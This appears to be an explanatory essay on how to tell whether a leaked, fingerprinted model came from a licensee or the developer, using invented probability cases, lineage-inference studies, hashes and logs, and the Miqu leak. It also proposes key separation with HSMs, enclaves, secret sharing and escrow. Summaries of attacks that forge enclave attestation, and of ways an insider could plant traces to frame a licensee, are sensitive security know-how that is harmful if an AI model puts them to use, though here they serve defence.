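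The number of licensees, 40, is easy to misapply in these calculations. In case B, the developer's 0.1% already includes the one-in-40 factor, so applying it again would count it twice. The calculation can also start from all 40 licensees, who at 1% each would leak 0.4 copies per year between them. Against the insider of case A, the prior odds are then 0.4 to 0.005, or 80 to 1. But a leak from one of the 40 licensees carries licensee 17's mark only one time in 40, while the insider's leak always carries it. The match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/40 and is evidence against the developer. The posterior odds are 80/40, or 2 to 1, the same as when the calculation starts from licensee 17 alone. The two methods agree as long as the arbiter doesn't take the prior odds from one and the likelihood ratio from the other.

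### Why nobody can measure the risks

The calculation needs leak rates, but leaks of marked models are too rare to estimate them from. Suppose the invented developer has had 40 licensees for three years, or 120 licensee-years, and knows of no leak. If each licensee had a 2.5% yearly risk of leaking, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of no leaks. The record therefore rules out a yearly rate of 10% but cannot distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

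The developer's own record is worse evidence, because there is only one developer. Even with a 63% yearly risk of a breach, a developer would go three years without one about one time in 20. At that rate, if an intruder takes one copy at random, licensee 17's copy has about a 1.6% chance of being stolen from the developer each year, and the probability that the leak came through licensee 17 falls to 39%. Three years without a breach are also consistent with a risk close to zero, which would make that probability almost 100%.

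Counting also misses thefts that nobody discovered. An average rate is a poor guide to deliberate framing, because framing depends on motive. The chance that someone at the developer wants to harm licensee 17 may be much higher during a contract dispute than the year before. The 0.02% in case C is the least certain figure, because it assumes that the separation works, which licensee 17 cannot check from outside.

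According to Hicks and colleagues, the court should set the prior odds and the expert should provide the likelihood ratio. They add that courts usually combine evidence by intuition and seldom apply Bayes' rule explicitly. For a leaked model, this division would stop the developer, which usually reads the mark, from also deciding how trustworthy its own staff are. The developer should report the match, state that it is about equally probable under both explanations, and leave the arbiter to estimate the leak rates. The arbiter can then calculate the probability of guilt using several sets of rates. If some reasonable rates make guilt probable and others make innocence probable, the arbiter needs other evidence.

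### Traces of the licensee's own work

Evidence is useful when it is more probable under one explanation than the other, and experiments can sometimes show by how much. *Forensic trace DNA analysis to answer activity-level questions* (Alviar, Wickenheiser and Hall, 2026) reports such an experiment for a murder case in which a suspect's DNA was on the snap of a knife sheath. It compared 20 simulated trials in which the suspect's thumb touched the snap with 20 in which he shook hands with somebody else, who then touched it. Direct contact left significantly more of his DNA. A developer can run similar trials, for instance by remaking a licensee's copy several times to see which features of the delivered copy recur.

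The best candidate for evidence against the licensee is a trace of something only the licensee did. Suppose licensee 17 fine-tuned its copy on 20,000 of its own customer letters. If the leaked file shows the effects of that training, it probably came from licensee 17, because the developer never had the letters.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, look for such effects without opening the weights. Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to its training examples, and models derived from it inherit the increase. For a set $P$ of examples, each consisting of an input $x$ and an expected output $y$, they compare model $m$ with an earlier model $f$ by

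$$\delta(f \to m) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(x,y) \in P} \big( S_m(x,y) - S_f(x,y) \big)$$

where $S$ is the average log-probability the model gives to each token of the output. If licensee 17's letters average −2.1 under the delivered copy and −1.4 under the leaked file, the difference is 0.7, so each token has become about twice as probable (e<sup>0.7</sup> ≈ 2). The expert should repeat the test on similar letters that licensee 17 never used for training. A model that someone else trained on ordinary business letters would improve on both sets.

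Ogawa and colleagues used these differences to reconstruct 25 small family trees of models. With the actual training examples, their method found the right parent 74% of the time, versus about 17% for a random guess in most of the trees. That is good for a method that uses only probabilities, but being wrong about one time in four is a high error rate for a dispute. They also assumed that the tester knew every fine-tuning task in the tree, and licensee 17 may not want to show its letters to anyone.

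An expert who has the leaked weights can compare them directly with another model's. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports a method that perfectly separated related models from unrelated ones on small benchmarks, even after fine-tuning, pruning (removing some weights) or quantisation. But all 40 marked copies are related, and the similarity score is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which model came first.

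In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a third model of the same family to work out which of two models is the parent. The parent can be pictured at the corner of a right angle, with a fine-tuned child at the end of each arm. Measured from the parent, the directions to the two children have a cosine of 0. Measured from one child, the directions to the parent and the other child are more similar, with a cosine of 0.71 if the arms are equally long. The model with the lower cosine is therefore probably the parent. In real language models, the cosine averaged 0.02 from the parent and 0.55 from the child, and the rule identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions.

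For licensee 17, the harder question is whether the leaked file descends from its in-house model or is a separate descendant of the marked copy. Li and colleagues tested a similar question, whether two models are parent and child or siblings, and reached a balanced accuracy of 82.4% (the average of the success rates on the two kinds of pair).

Quantisation to eight bits barely affected their test of direction, which still gave the right answer in 794 of 800 decisions when only the child was quantised. Their tests did not cover four bits, the format of the 35-gigabyte copy in the inventory. Further training can do more damage. If a thief's training changes the model ten times as much as licensee 17's did, in an unrelated direction, the cosine between licensee 17's change and the total change is 1/√(1 + 10²), or about 0.10, a remaining trace that an expert could easily miss.

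A trace also doesn't show who leaked the model if both sides had it. If licensee 17 sent its fine-tuned model to the developer's support team for repair, either of them could have leaked it. An insider who wants to frame licensee 17 could plant a trace by fine-tuning a remade copy on text from licensee 17's website or support requests.

*FIT-Print* (2025) describes a related fraud, in which a dishonest developer crafts a fingerprint to claim somebody else's model. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) considers false claims that one model descends from another, but assumes that a platform keeps the parent model's records out of the attacker's reach. In a dispute with licensee 17, the developer keeps those records itself. Li and colleagues' validation excludes deliberate tampering.

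An arbiter can allow for planting in the likelihood ratio. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% of leaks through licensee 17 would show traces of its fine-tuning, and that 5% of leaks through the developer would show them because someone had planted them. Finding the trace then has a likelihood ratio of 12 and raises the odds in case A from 2:1 to 24:1, a probability of 96%. If the developer's staff had the training letters and could plant the trace in 30% of leaks, the ratio would be only 2 and the probability 80%.

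The absence of a trace is also evidence. With the original figures, 40% of leaks through the licensee and 95% of leaks through the developer would lack it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.42, which lowers the probability that the leak came through the licensee in case A from 67% to 46%. The change is modest because licensee 17 probably also kept the file as it arrived, and an employee who knew about these tests would leak that copy.

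Traces of conversion are usually weaker evidence. A leaked file in the four-bit format that licensee 17 uses is weak evidence when half the industry uses the same tool. An unusual setting would be better evidence. Some quantisation tools also use sample texts to choose their settings, which affects the rounding. If licensee 17 had supplied private texts, rounding that depends on them would also be better evidence.

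### Exact files and unsent versions

If the leaked file has the same hash as the delivered one, the two are almost certainly identical bit for bit. This match proves nothing about the source of the leak if the developer's marking method produces an identical file every time. But if remade copies differ, as they usually do after fine-tuning, the leaked file must be the delivered copy or a stored duplicate of it.

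*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how far repeated training runs can drift apart. The researchers retrained released models from their original random seeds and reproduced the starting weights exactly. At step 1,250, however, their 150-million-weight model differed from the released one by 1.15 times the overall size of the released model's weights. A short fine-tuning run should drift much less than training from scratch, but one changed bit is enough to change a hash.

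Developers can prevent this drift. *OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes a run that repeats exactly on one machine from a run that gives the same bits on different hardware, and provides software that lets outsiders audit any step of its model's training on commodity machines. This repeatability helps auditors, but a developer that made its marking process equally repeatable could remake licensee 17's file exactly, and the hash would no longer distinguish the developer's copy from the licensee's.

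Suppose in case A remade copies always differ, and the insider's 0.5% consists of a 0.4% chance of remaking the copy and a 0.1% chance of taking a stored one. A matching hash eliminates the 0.4%. If thieves on both sides are equally likely to leave the file unaltered, the odds that the leak came from licensee 17 rise from 2:1 to 10:1, or 91%. If the developer had deleted every stored copy, a match would point almost entirely to licensee 17. One forgotten copy on a delivery server would undo that conclusion, so the inventory matters here too.

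A hash that doesn't match proves much less, because quantisation alone would change it. An expert can sometimes still identify the source by quantising the delivered copy with the tool the thief probably used and checking whether the result is identical to the leaked file. This test can distinguish the delivered copy from a remade one because quantisation doesn't remove every difference between them. Suppose a weight is 0.0312 in the delivered copy and 0.0314 in the remade one, and quantisation rounds to the nearest 0.01. Both become 0.03. But if differences of this size run through the whole model, about 2% of the weights will round to different values, which is 1.4 billion weights out of 70 billion. Further training rules out an exact match, and the expert can then only measure which of the two copies is closer to the leaked file.

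This comparison needs a reliable original. If the developer has deleted its copy, licensee 17 may hold the only one left and could alter it after the accusation. A hash that both sides recorded at delivery would show whether the file is the original.

The clearest evidence in a licensee's favour is that the leaked copy is a version the developer never delivered to it. For example, the release team might mark version 2.1 for licensee 17, find a fault during testing and send version 2.2 instead. If 2.1 then leaks with licensee 17's mark, licensee 17 can hardly be the source unless it broke into the developer's systems. This reasoning depends on complete delivery records, since a support engineer may have sent 2.1 informally to help with a problem. Such evidence will also appear only if the thief was ignorant or careless, because anyone framing licensee 17 on purpose would check which version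 it had received.

### Dates and access records

A leak that happened before delivery clears the licensee. If someone posted the file on 3 March and licensee 17 first downloaded it on 10 March, the copy came from the developer's side, or from a courier or server in between. A post on 20 March wouldn't prove that the licensee leaked the file, since an insider at the developer could have taken it in February and waited. The arbiter should rely on the date the download site recorded, since anyone can change the dates inside a file.

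Dates also change the prior odds, because the two sides may have held the copy for different lengths of time. Suppose licensee 17 had the model for two years and then deleted it, while the developer could reproduce it for five. With the yearly rates of case B, the totals are about 2% for the licensee and 0.5% for the developer, so the odds are 4 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

Access records can narrow the period further. If a log showed that a support engineer copied licensee 17's model to an external drive two days before the leak, that would be strong evidence against the developer. A similar entry in licensee 17's own log would be strong evidence against the licensee. More often, each side produces a log with nothing suspicious.

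The value of a clean log depends on how often a real leak would leave it clean. If licensee 17's network monitoring misses one large transfer in five, the log has a 20% chance of being clean if the copy left through that network and about a 100% chance if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.2, and the probability in case A falls from 67% to 29%. If licensee 17's administrators can edit the log, it might have a 90% chance of being clean even after a leak, and the probability falls only to 64%.

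Similar doubts apply to the developer, whose clean logs would count against licensee 17. Monitoring for large transfers would miss the theft of a small marking secret, so the logs are informative only if they also record who read the secrets and who ran the marking code.

An arbiter can multiply the likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent given each explanation. An insider who plants traces of licensee 17's fine-tuning will probably choose licensee 17's usual file format too. Counting the traces and the format as independent evidence would exaggerate the case against licensee 17.

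### The Miqu leak of January 2024

The best-known case of a developer blaming a customer for a leak and mentioning a watermark is Mistral's. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and an anonymous user linked to it on the message board 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that some people suspected Mistral of leaking the model itself. Mistral already had a habit of unusual releases. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, it had published its previous model through a torrent, a way of sharing files directly between users.

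On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, replied on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model (post reproduced in Dataconomy, 2024). He added that Mistral had retrained this model from Meta's Llama 2 and distributed it "quite openly". He did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files, and only suggested on the model's page that the poster "might consider attribution".

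Mensch named neither the customer nor the employee. He also did not explain in his statement what kind of watermark the model had, whether each customer's was different, or whether Mistral used it to identify the source. An identical watermark in every copy would show that the model was Mistral's but not which customer had leaked it. *Might consider attribution*, the discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, contains no test of the watermark. One user there claimed that Mistral had shared a quantised version with some partners, but gave no evidence.

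Even if the watermark was unique to one customer, it would not have ruled out the suspicion that Mistral had leaked the model, since Mistral made the marked copy. Mistral also published no access logs, delivery records or file comparisons that would show whether the leak came from Mistral or the customer. But nothing public suggests that the attribution was wrong. Mistral may have had an admission from the employee or records from the customer, and either would have been much better evidence than the watermark.

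## Dividing keys and duties so that no one person can rebuild a copy

In case C, the developer's yearly risk of leaking licensee 17's copy was only 0.02%, assuming that nobody at the developer could make the copy alone. But in the inventory, 13 people still could after the developer had deleted every finished copy. To justify a figure like 0.02%, the developer has to produce and deliver copies so that no one person can read both the unmarked weights and the marking secrets.

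The procedure below is a proposal. It combines equipment that already exists, but some of that equipment is weaker than its makers' brochures suggest.

### A delivery in six steps

The procedure needs two kinds of protected hardware. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that creates keys and uses them without revealing them. It is far too small to hold a 140-gigabyte model, so the marking has to happen in an enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the machine's administrators cannot read it. The processor also signs an attestation report containing a measurement, which is a hash of the program the enclave loaded. A key broker is a service that checks this report and releases keys to the enclave only if the report passes.

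1. Generate. The HSM creates licensee 17's marking secret from its own random source. It releases the secret only in encrypted form, and only to an enclave running the approved marking program. Everyone has to trust the HSM's manufacturer. An auditor can check the device's certification and confirm that its settings forbid exporting a readable secret.

2. Embed. The key broker gives the same enclave the key to the unmarked weights, and the program embeds the mark. It should also draw fresh random numbers for the training run and discard them afterwards, so that anyone who later repeats the run gets a slightly different file. This step relies on the chip maker and on the program's code. An auditor can read the code, compile it and compare its hash with the measurement in the report.

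3. Encrypt. The program encrypts the marked copy so that only licensee 17's private key can open it. A leftover file on the delivery server is then harmless, and licensee 17 can download it again if its own storage fails. The weak point is the matching public key. An insider who substitutes their own will receive licensee 17's marked copy. The attestation report should therefore include a hash of the public key, which an auditor can compare with the one licensee 17 reads out over the telephone.

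4. Commit. Before encrypting the copy, the program computes its hash $h$. The developer publishes $H(h \,\|\, r)$, where $H$ is a hash function and $r$ is a random number that both sides keep. If it published $h$ itself beside licensee 17's name, any stranger who found the leaked file could name licensee 17 as the culprit. Licensee 17 decrypts its copy, computes the same value and countersigns it. An auditor can check the date and both signatures. Large models usually consist of many files, and the model-signing format of OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, offers a useful pattern: it lists a hash for every file and puts one signature over the whole list.

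5. Erase. The program shuts down, and the enclave's memory becomes unreadable. Both sides have to trust that the program did not write a readable copy anywhere else. An auditor can search the code for a function that would do so.

6. Keep. The developer keeps what it needs to detect the mark, along with the register entry, the commitment and the attestation report. An auditor can list these stores and test whether any one employee's login opens both the weights and the secrets.

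The random numbers in step 2 keep anyone from repeating the run exactly, so a leaked file that matches the hash committed in step 4 cannot be a rebuilt copy.

### Four roles and six pairs

The procedure protects licensee 17 only if different people control different parts of it. Suppose the developer creates four roles. The custodian holds the unmarked weights and approves each release of the key to those weights to an enclave. The marking operator starts the marking program but cannot read the weights or the secrets. The register holder knows which numbered mark belongs to which licensee. The investigator holds the detection keys, labelled only by number, and tests suspect copies.

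None of the four can make a marked copy alone, but some pairs can.

| Pair | Could they make a marked copy? |
|---|---|
| Custodian and marking operator | Yes, if the HSM allows a second run with an old secret. They supply their own public key and receive the result |
| Custodian and investigator | Yes, if the detection key is also the marking secret. They can fine-tune the weights on any suitable machine |
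| Custodian and register holder | No, they have weights and names but no secrets |
| Marking operator and investigator | No, they have secrets but no readable weights |
| Marking operator and register holder | No, the custodian has to approve the run |
| Register holder and investigator | No, but they know whose secret is whose and lack only a set of weights |

Suppose each role has a 5% chance per year of being compromised, by a dishonest holder or an intruder, independently of the others. The chance that the custodian and at least one of the operator and investigator are compromised is then 0.05 × (1 − 0.95²), or 0.49%. The developer can stop the custodian and operator from making a copy alone by configuring the HSM to reuse a secret only with the register holder's approval. That lowers the total to about 0.26%, nearly all of it from the custodian and investigator. If the investigator's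 detection key also could not embed a mark, making a copy would require the custodian, operator and register holder together, and the risk would fall to 0.05³, or about 0.01%.

The separation also has to cover the marking code, which all 300 engineers in the original inventory might have been able to change. An altered program has a different measurement, so the key broker will not release keys to it until somebody approves the new version. That approval should require two people, neither of them the marking operator.

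### Detecting a mark without being able to make it

A detection key is safe to hand out only if detecting a mark takes less information than embedding it. The matrix-based marks of Chen and colleagues and trigger-and-response marks don't meet this condition, because detecting them requires the same secrets as embedding them.

In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, testing a model takes only the trigger and the expected output, while embedding a fingerprint uses the generator. This appears to separate the two tasks, but an investigator who knows the trigger and output can use ordinary fine-tuning to train the same response into any copy of the weights.

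An investigator who receives licensee 17's prompts, but only a hash of each response, can check for the licensee's mark without being able to copy it. The investigator can send a prompt to a suspect model, hash the answer and compare, but cannot train another model to give a response they don't know. This fails for one-token responses, because a laptop can hash all 128,000 or so tokens in a typical vocabulary in under a second. A response of eight random tokens has about 7 × 10<sup>40</sup> possibilities, which is too many to try.

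Long random responses are the kind of absurd answer that Nasery and colleagues avoided because learning many of them harms a model. They are also fragile. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that small variations in the input or output often disable marks based on exact pairs, and a hash tolerates no variation. The paper instead puts a signal in the answers to a whole class of questions, such as any question in French, but this leaves no fixed text to hash. And once a leaked copy answers the prompts, the investigator knows the responses and could embed them from then on.

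Splitting the list is probably more practical. Licensee 17's copy could be trained on 100 pairs, with the investigator given 50 and the HSM keeping the rest. A copy made by the custodian and the investigator together would contain only the investigator's 50. If a leaked file passes on those 50 and fails on the others, somebody has probably forged it, because a thief's retraining or compression should damage both halves about equally. The arbiter can test the reserved pairs inside an enclave, so that nobody learns them before the dispute is over.

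### Splitting a key among five people

The HSM needs a key before it will work, and whoever holds that key can misuse the device. The developer can split the key with threshold secret sharing, a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. In a 3-of-5 scheme, five people each hold a share. Any three shares recover the key, but two reveal nothing about it.

The method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the key is 42. The developer picks two random numbers, say 5 and 3, and forms

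$$f(x) = 42 + 5x + 3x^2$$

The five holders receive f(1) = 50, f(2) = 64, f(3) = 84, f(4) = 110 and f(5) = 142. The first three can compute the key as f(0) = 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42. Two holders cannot, because for every possible key, some parabola passes through their two points and has that key as f(0). Real systems use very large numbers and do the arithmetic modulo a prime, so that two shares don't make any key more likely than another.

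If each holder is compromised independently with probability 5%, the probability that three or more fall is

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.05)^3(0.95)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.05)^4(0.95) + (0.05)^5 \approx 0.0012$$

If a key is split into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it, and each share has an independent 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that enough shares are stolen to rebuild the key is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single holder. The developer can also still recover the key if two holders lose their shares. Requiring all five shares would protect better against theft, but if each holder had a 5% chance of losing a share, the developer would have a 23% chance of being unable to recover the key.

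Suppose the five holders keep their shares on company laptops, and one administrator manages all five. An intruder who takes over the administrator's account gets every share at once. Without that account, the chance of an intruder getting enough shares is 0.12%. If the account, like each holder, has a 5% chance of being compromised, the total risk is 5% + 95% × 0.12%, or 5.1%, which is slightly worse than leaving the whole key with one holder. Even if the administrator's risk is only 1%, the total is 1.1%, almost ten times the original 0.12%. A backup system or faulty software update shared by all five laptops creates the same problem. A manager who can order three of the holders to cooperate also defeats the scheme, even if the laptops are managed separately.

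Secret sharing also protects the key only while it is in pieces. If three holders type their shares into an ordinary computer, whoever controls that computer has the key, so the holders should enter their shares directly into the HSM.

### The internet's root key

The operators of the internet's domain name system (DNS) have divided control of its root key in this way since 2010. DNS converts names such as example.org into network addresses, and an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can check the answers. Trust in those signatures starts from the single root key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), a function of the non-profit ICANN, keeps the key in HSMs. These never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), by a ceremony witness.

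Two organisations have to cooperate to use the key. A month or two before each signing ceremony, the US company Verisign prepares a request containing the public keys for the next quarter, and IANA signs it, according to CircleID (2023). Stackscale reports that two safe controllers open two safes at the ceremony. Three crypto officers, volunteers from the internet community, then help open the deposit boxes that hold their smart cards. Each box needs two keys, and the officer has only one. Three of the seven smart cards activate the HSM while an outside auditor watches. If each card had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of losing three or more of the seven to an attacker would be 0.38%. That is about three times the chance if there were only five cards and three were still needed, but with seven ICANN could lose four cards and still use the HSM.

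Much of the scheme's credibility comes from its openness. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs of past ceremonies, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the officers at both sites, some of whom served for 14 years. A developer may not want to publish as much, but it could show its licensees the same kind of material.

The model developer could hold one ceremony per release. The register holder would bring a request listing 40 public keys, and the share holders would activate the HSM for exactly 40 markings. The share holders could not watch all of the work. A signature takes a fraction of a second, but Russinovich and colleagues reported that one marking run on an eight-billion-weight model took almost nine hours. Forty such runs in sequence would take about two weeks, so the share holders would have to approve the batch and rely on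 the enclave to carry it out.

The DNS operators also had to depart from their own plans. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, write that the pandemic forced ICANN to replace in-person attendance with remote attendance in 2021. In 2023 ICANN generated a new root key and then retired it because the manufacturer had stopped supporting its HSMs. A replacement key, generated in 2024 on another manufacturer's devices, began signing on 11 October 2026. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), ICANN reported that the switch was completed on schedule, though it was still assessing reports of some affected systems.

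Marking secrets may have to last for years, since an old copy of the model can leak long after delivery. The developer will then have to move the secrets to new hardware security modules (HSMs) as old ones are replaced, and each move could leave a stray copy behind. The agenda for the August 2026 ceremony in *DNSSEC Information* included the destruction of two HSMs. A developer should also schedule the destruction of its old HSMs and invite a witness.

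### What enclaves can and cannot guarantee in 2026

Confidential computing uses enclaves to keep data secret during processing, and it now works for large models. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, it protects the weights in the processor, in the graphics processors' memory and on the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a key broker that releases a model's key only after attestation, as the delivery procedure requires.

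Some developers already use the technology to restrict themselves. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, says it can no longer see the data that customers process in its Model Vault product. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish the software so that independent auditors can confirm that it does not log or export data. A marking program needs the same kind of scrutiny because attestation proves which code an enclave loaded but cannot prove that the code is correct (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026).

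The same primer states that AMD's design trusts whoever physically hosts the machine. This is reasonable for a hospital that rents computers from a cloud company, but a poor fit for a developer that runs the marking enclave in its own building, because that developer is both the host and the party whose access the enclave should limit.

Physical attacks are also cheap. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's memory and processor and records the traffic. The processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). By matching these repetitions, Chuang and colleagues recovered an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. With that key they could sign reports for enclaves that did not exist, and they passed NVIDIA's attestation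 while running programs with no protection. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues expect the attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future, because Intel told them it cannot fix the encryption on current processors with an update.

On some older processors, an attacker does not need to open the case. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's Milan generation, the company's first with this type of enclave. Shen and Qin extracted the secret from which each chip derives its attestation keys, so they could forge a report for any version of the chip's firmware. The attack requires full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which is roughly the access the four platform administrators have. AMD replied that no action was necessary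 because the attack builds on a flaw it had already disclosed, but an auditor should still reject reports from these chips.

The developer can reduce the physical risk by running the marking enclave in a data centre that its own staff cannot enter. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an ordinary attestation report does not show where a machine is, and proposes matching it with a second report, signed by the cloud provider, so that a verifier can confirm the location. Licensee 17 would then have to trust the cloud provider as well as the chip maker, but the developer could no longer open the machine. An enclave in the developer's own machine room is still useful against an engineer who has a login but no physical access.

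### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed standard for delivering closed weights. The weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets the conditions in a signed policy. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, both the model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key-release service, sign this policy, which lists the approved versions of the software that will run the model. The key broker issues a single-use challenge, checks the machine's answer and encrypts the model key so that only that machine can use it. The machine must renew its authorisation regularly or stop and wipe the key.

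The public tests do not cover everything in this description. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that all 91 cases in the test suite pass. They check the protocol's logic against synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of graphics processors. In a demonstration by the standard's designers, the broker released a placeholder key to approved software and refused it to a modified version, but the demonstration used no model or real enclave. OPAQUE says it also ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. That is better evidence that the exchange works on real hardware, although an outsider cannot repeat it with the public quickstart.

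Even if the hardware runs are sound, a valid signature does not distinguish a genuine chip from an attacker who has extracted the chip's key, so the physical attacks on attestation apply here too. Attestation also does not remove an export function from approved software, as the Agentic AI Foundation notes.

A more basic problem for licensee 17 is that the manifest does not by itself stop the developer from making another copy with licensee 17's mark and releasing it. The manifest controls when the licensee's hardware can unlock the weights. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique told Help Net Security that it "protects the model from the customer".

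It does shift the odds in licensee 17's favour. If the licensee's staff can use the model but cannot read the file, the yearly risk of a leak through the licensee might fall from 1% to 0.1%. In case A, the probability that a leaked copy came through the licensee would then drop from 67% to 17%. A developer that adopts the manifest without restricting its own access therefore weakens any later accusation.

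The developer could also apply the same mechanism to itself. It could write a manifest for the unmarked weights that lists the marking program as the only approved software, and give the second signature to someone the marking operator cannot overrule. OPAQUE's tests do not cover this use, but the key-release check would be the same.

### Never holding the marked copy

Despite the safeguards described so far, the developer can still make a copy if enough people cooperate or enough hardware fails. An asymmetric scheme, in which only the buyer ever holds the marked copy, would prevent this. Memon and Wong (1999) proposed one for digital media in *Buyer-seller watermarking protocol based on amplitude modulation*.

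The protocol adds the mark while the data is encrypted. It uses El Gamal encryption, in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their product. Suppose the buyer's secret mark is a long list of 98s and 102s, each of which will lower or raise one value by 2%. The seller receives the list encrypted with the buyer's public key and shuffles it into a secret order. If an encrypted 102 is matched with the seller's value 490, the seller encrypts 490 with the same key and multiplies the two encrypted numbers. The buyer decrypts the result, 49,980, and divides by 100 to get 499.8. The seller never sees the 102 or the 499.8. The buyer knows its list but not the new order, so it cannot tell whether the original value was 490, raised by 2%, or 510, lowered by 2%.

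A dishonest buyer could send an encrypted mark that changes nothing. In *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (2010), the seller addresses a similar problem by choosing a few positions at random and asking the buyer to reveal the mark there. One drawback, according to the paper, is that the buyer learns some of the positions the seller relies on and can try to alter them before leaking the copy.

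If a scheme like this worked for model weights, a match would help show whether the developer or the licensee leaked the copy. Unlike in the other schemes, the developer could not make the licensee's file, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations would be very large instead of 1.

No one has publicly demonstrated Memon and Wong's protocol on the weights of a large language model. One obstacle is size, because with a 2,048-bit key each two-byte weight becomes a 512-byte El Gamal ciphertext, and the 140-gigabyte model would grow to about 36 terabytes. The developer could instead mark just one layer of 67 million weights, which would need 34 gigabytes. A harder obstacle is that most model marks come from fine-tuning, and fine-tuning a model towards a mark the developer cannot read would require training on encrypted data. A fixed pattern of small changes would suit the protocol better,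 but a developer would have to test whether it could survive a thief's retraining and leave the model as good as before.

### How the separation fails

Old backups are the most likely point of failure, because the developer may introduce the new procedure without cleaning up after the old one. If last year's backup contains the marking secrets in readable form, the three backup administrators can restore them without leaving a record in any HSM. An auditor can check total storage use, which should fall by 5.6 terabytes when the developer deletes one full set of finished copies. A smaller drop suggests that some copies remain. The auditor can also pick a backup from before the change, have someone restore it and search it for secrets.

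Emergency access is harder to remove, since a developer needs some way to recover when three of the five share holders are unreachable. In NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, the model provider separately approves any such "break-glass" route. The warning signs are an emergency account that one person can open, or one that staff use for routine work because the normal procedure is slow. An auditor can ask who could get a copy marked tonight if the HSM broke, and if one person could do it alone, the developer does not have key separation.

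Reused seeds are easy to miss because the marks still work. The six members of the release team could read the old secrets, and some may have kept them. If the developer loads those secrets into its new HSM to avoid changing the register, anyone who kept them can still embed the same marks once they obtain a set of weights. The same risk arises if an engineer tests a seed on an ordinary machine and the developer later assigns it to a customer. The HSM can report a hash of every seed it uses, which lets an auditor spot repeats across licensees or model versions without learning any seed. The developer should use secrets from before the change only to detect old copies.

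Erasure is the only step that nobody can fully verify. The Agentic AI Foundation concedes that a program's record of wiping a key does not prove that the key is gone from memory. Witnesses can watch someone crush an HSM, but watching someone delete a file doesn't tell them whether a duplicate exists elsewhere. The developer can show that the approved program had no function for exporting a readable copy, and that the copies it still stores can be opened only with licensee 17's private key. A contract should promise those two things because licensee 17 can check them, whereas it cannot check that no other copy exists.

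## Placing keys, records or copies with a third party

The developer's own staff hold every role and key share in the delivery procedure, so their managers can still undo the separation of duties. The developer can reduce that risk by placing some of the material with an escrow agent, an independent party that releases what it holds only under agreed conditions. Software companies already store source code with such agents so that customers can get it if the supplier fails. Here the agent would instead guard against framing, and how well it does so depends on what it holds and who held it before.

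### Four things an agent could hold

| The agent holds | What the developer can no longer do alone | What the agent could do alone | How a leak investigation runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking secrets | Embed or read a licensee's mark | Read marks, and make a marked copy if it ever gets a set of weights | The agent tests the suspect copy and reports the result |
| Assignment register | Tell whose mark is whose | Name the wrong licensee | The developer reads a numbered mark and the agent supplies the name |
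| Sealed reference copy | Nothing, since it can still remake the copy | Leak the copy, if it can open the seal | The agent compares the suspect file with the delivered one |
| One share of a split key | Start the HSM, if the agent's share is compulsory | Block every marking and every test | The developer and the agent start the HSM together for one test |

Moving the register to an agent mainly protects a licensee from an insider who has chosen a victim. Without the register, the insider in case A, who wants to harm licensee 17, would have to pick one of 40 marks at random, and the yearly risk to licensee 17 would fall from 0.5% to 0.0125%. The odds that a leak came through licensee 17 would rise from 2:1 to 80:1. The random thief in case B does not need the register, so that risk stays the same. The developer must also be unable to see which secret went into which delivery, or its delivery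 log becomes a second register. Each licensee should keep a signed copy of its own entry so that the agent cannot quietly change it.

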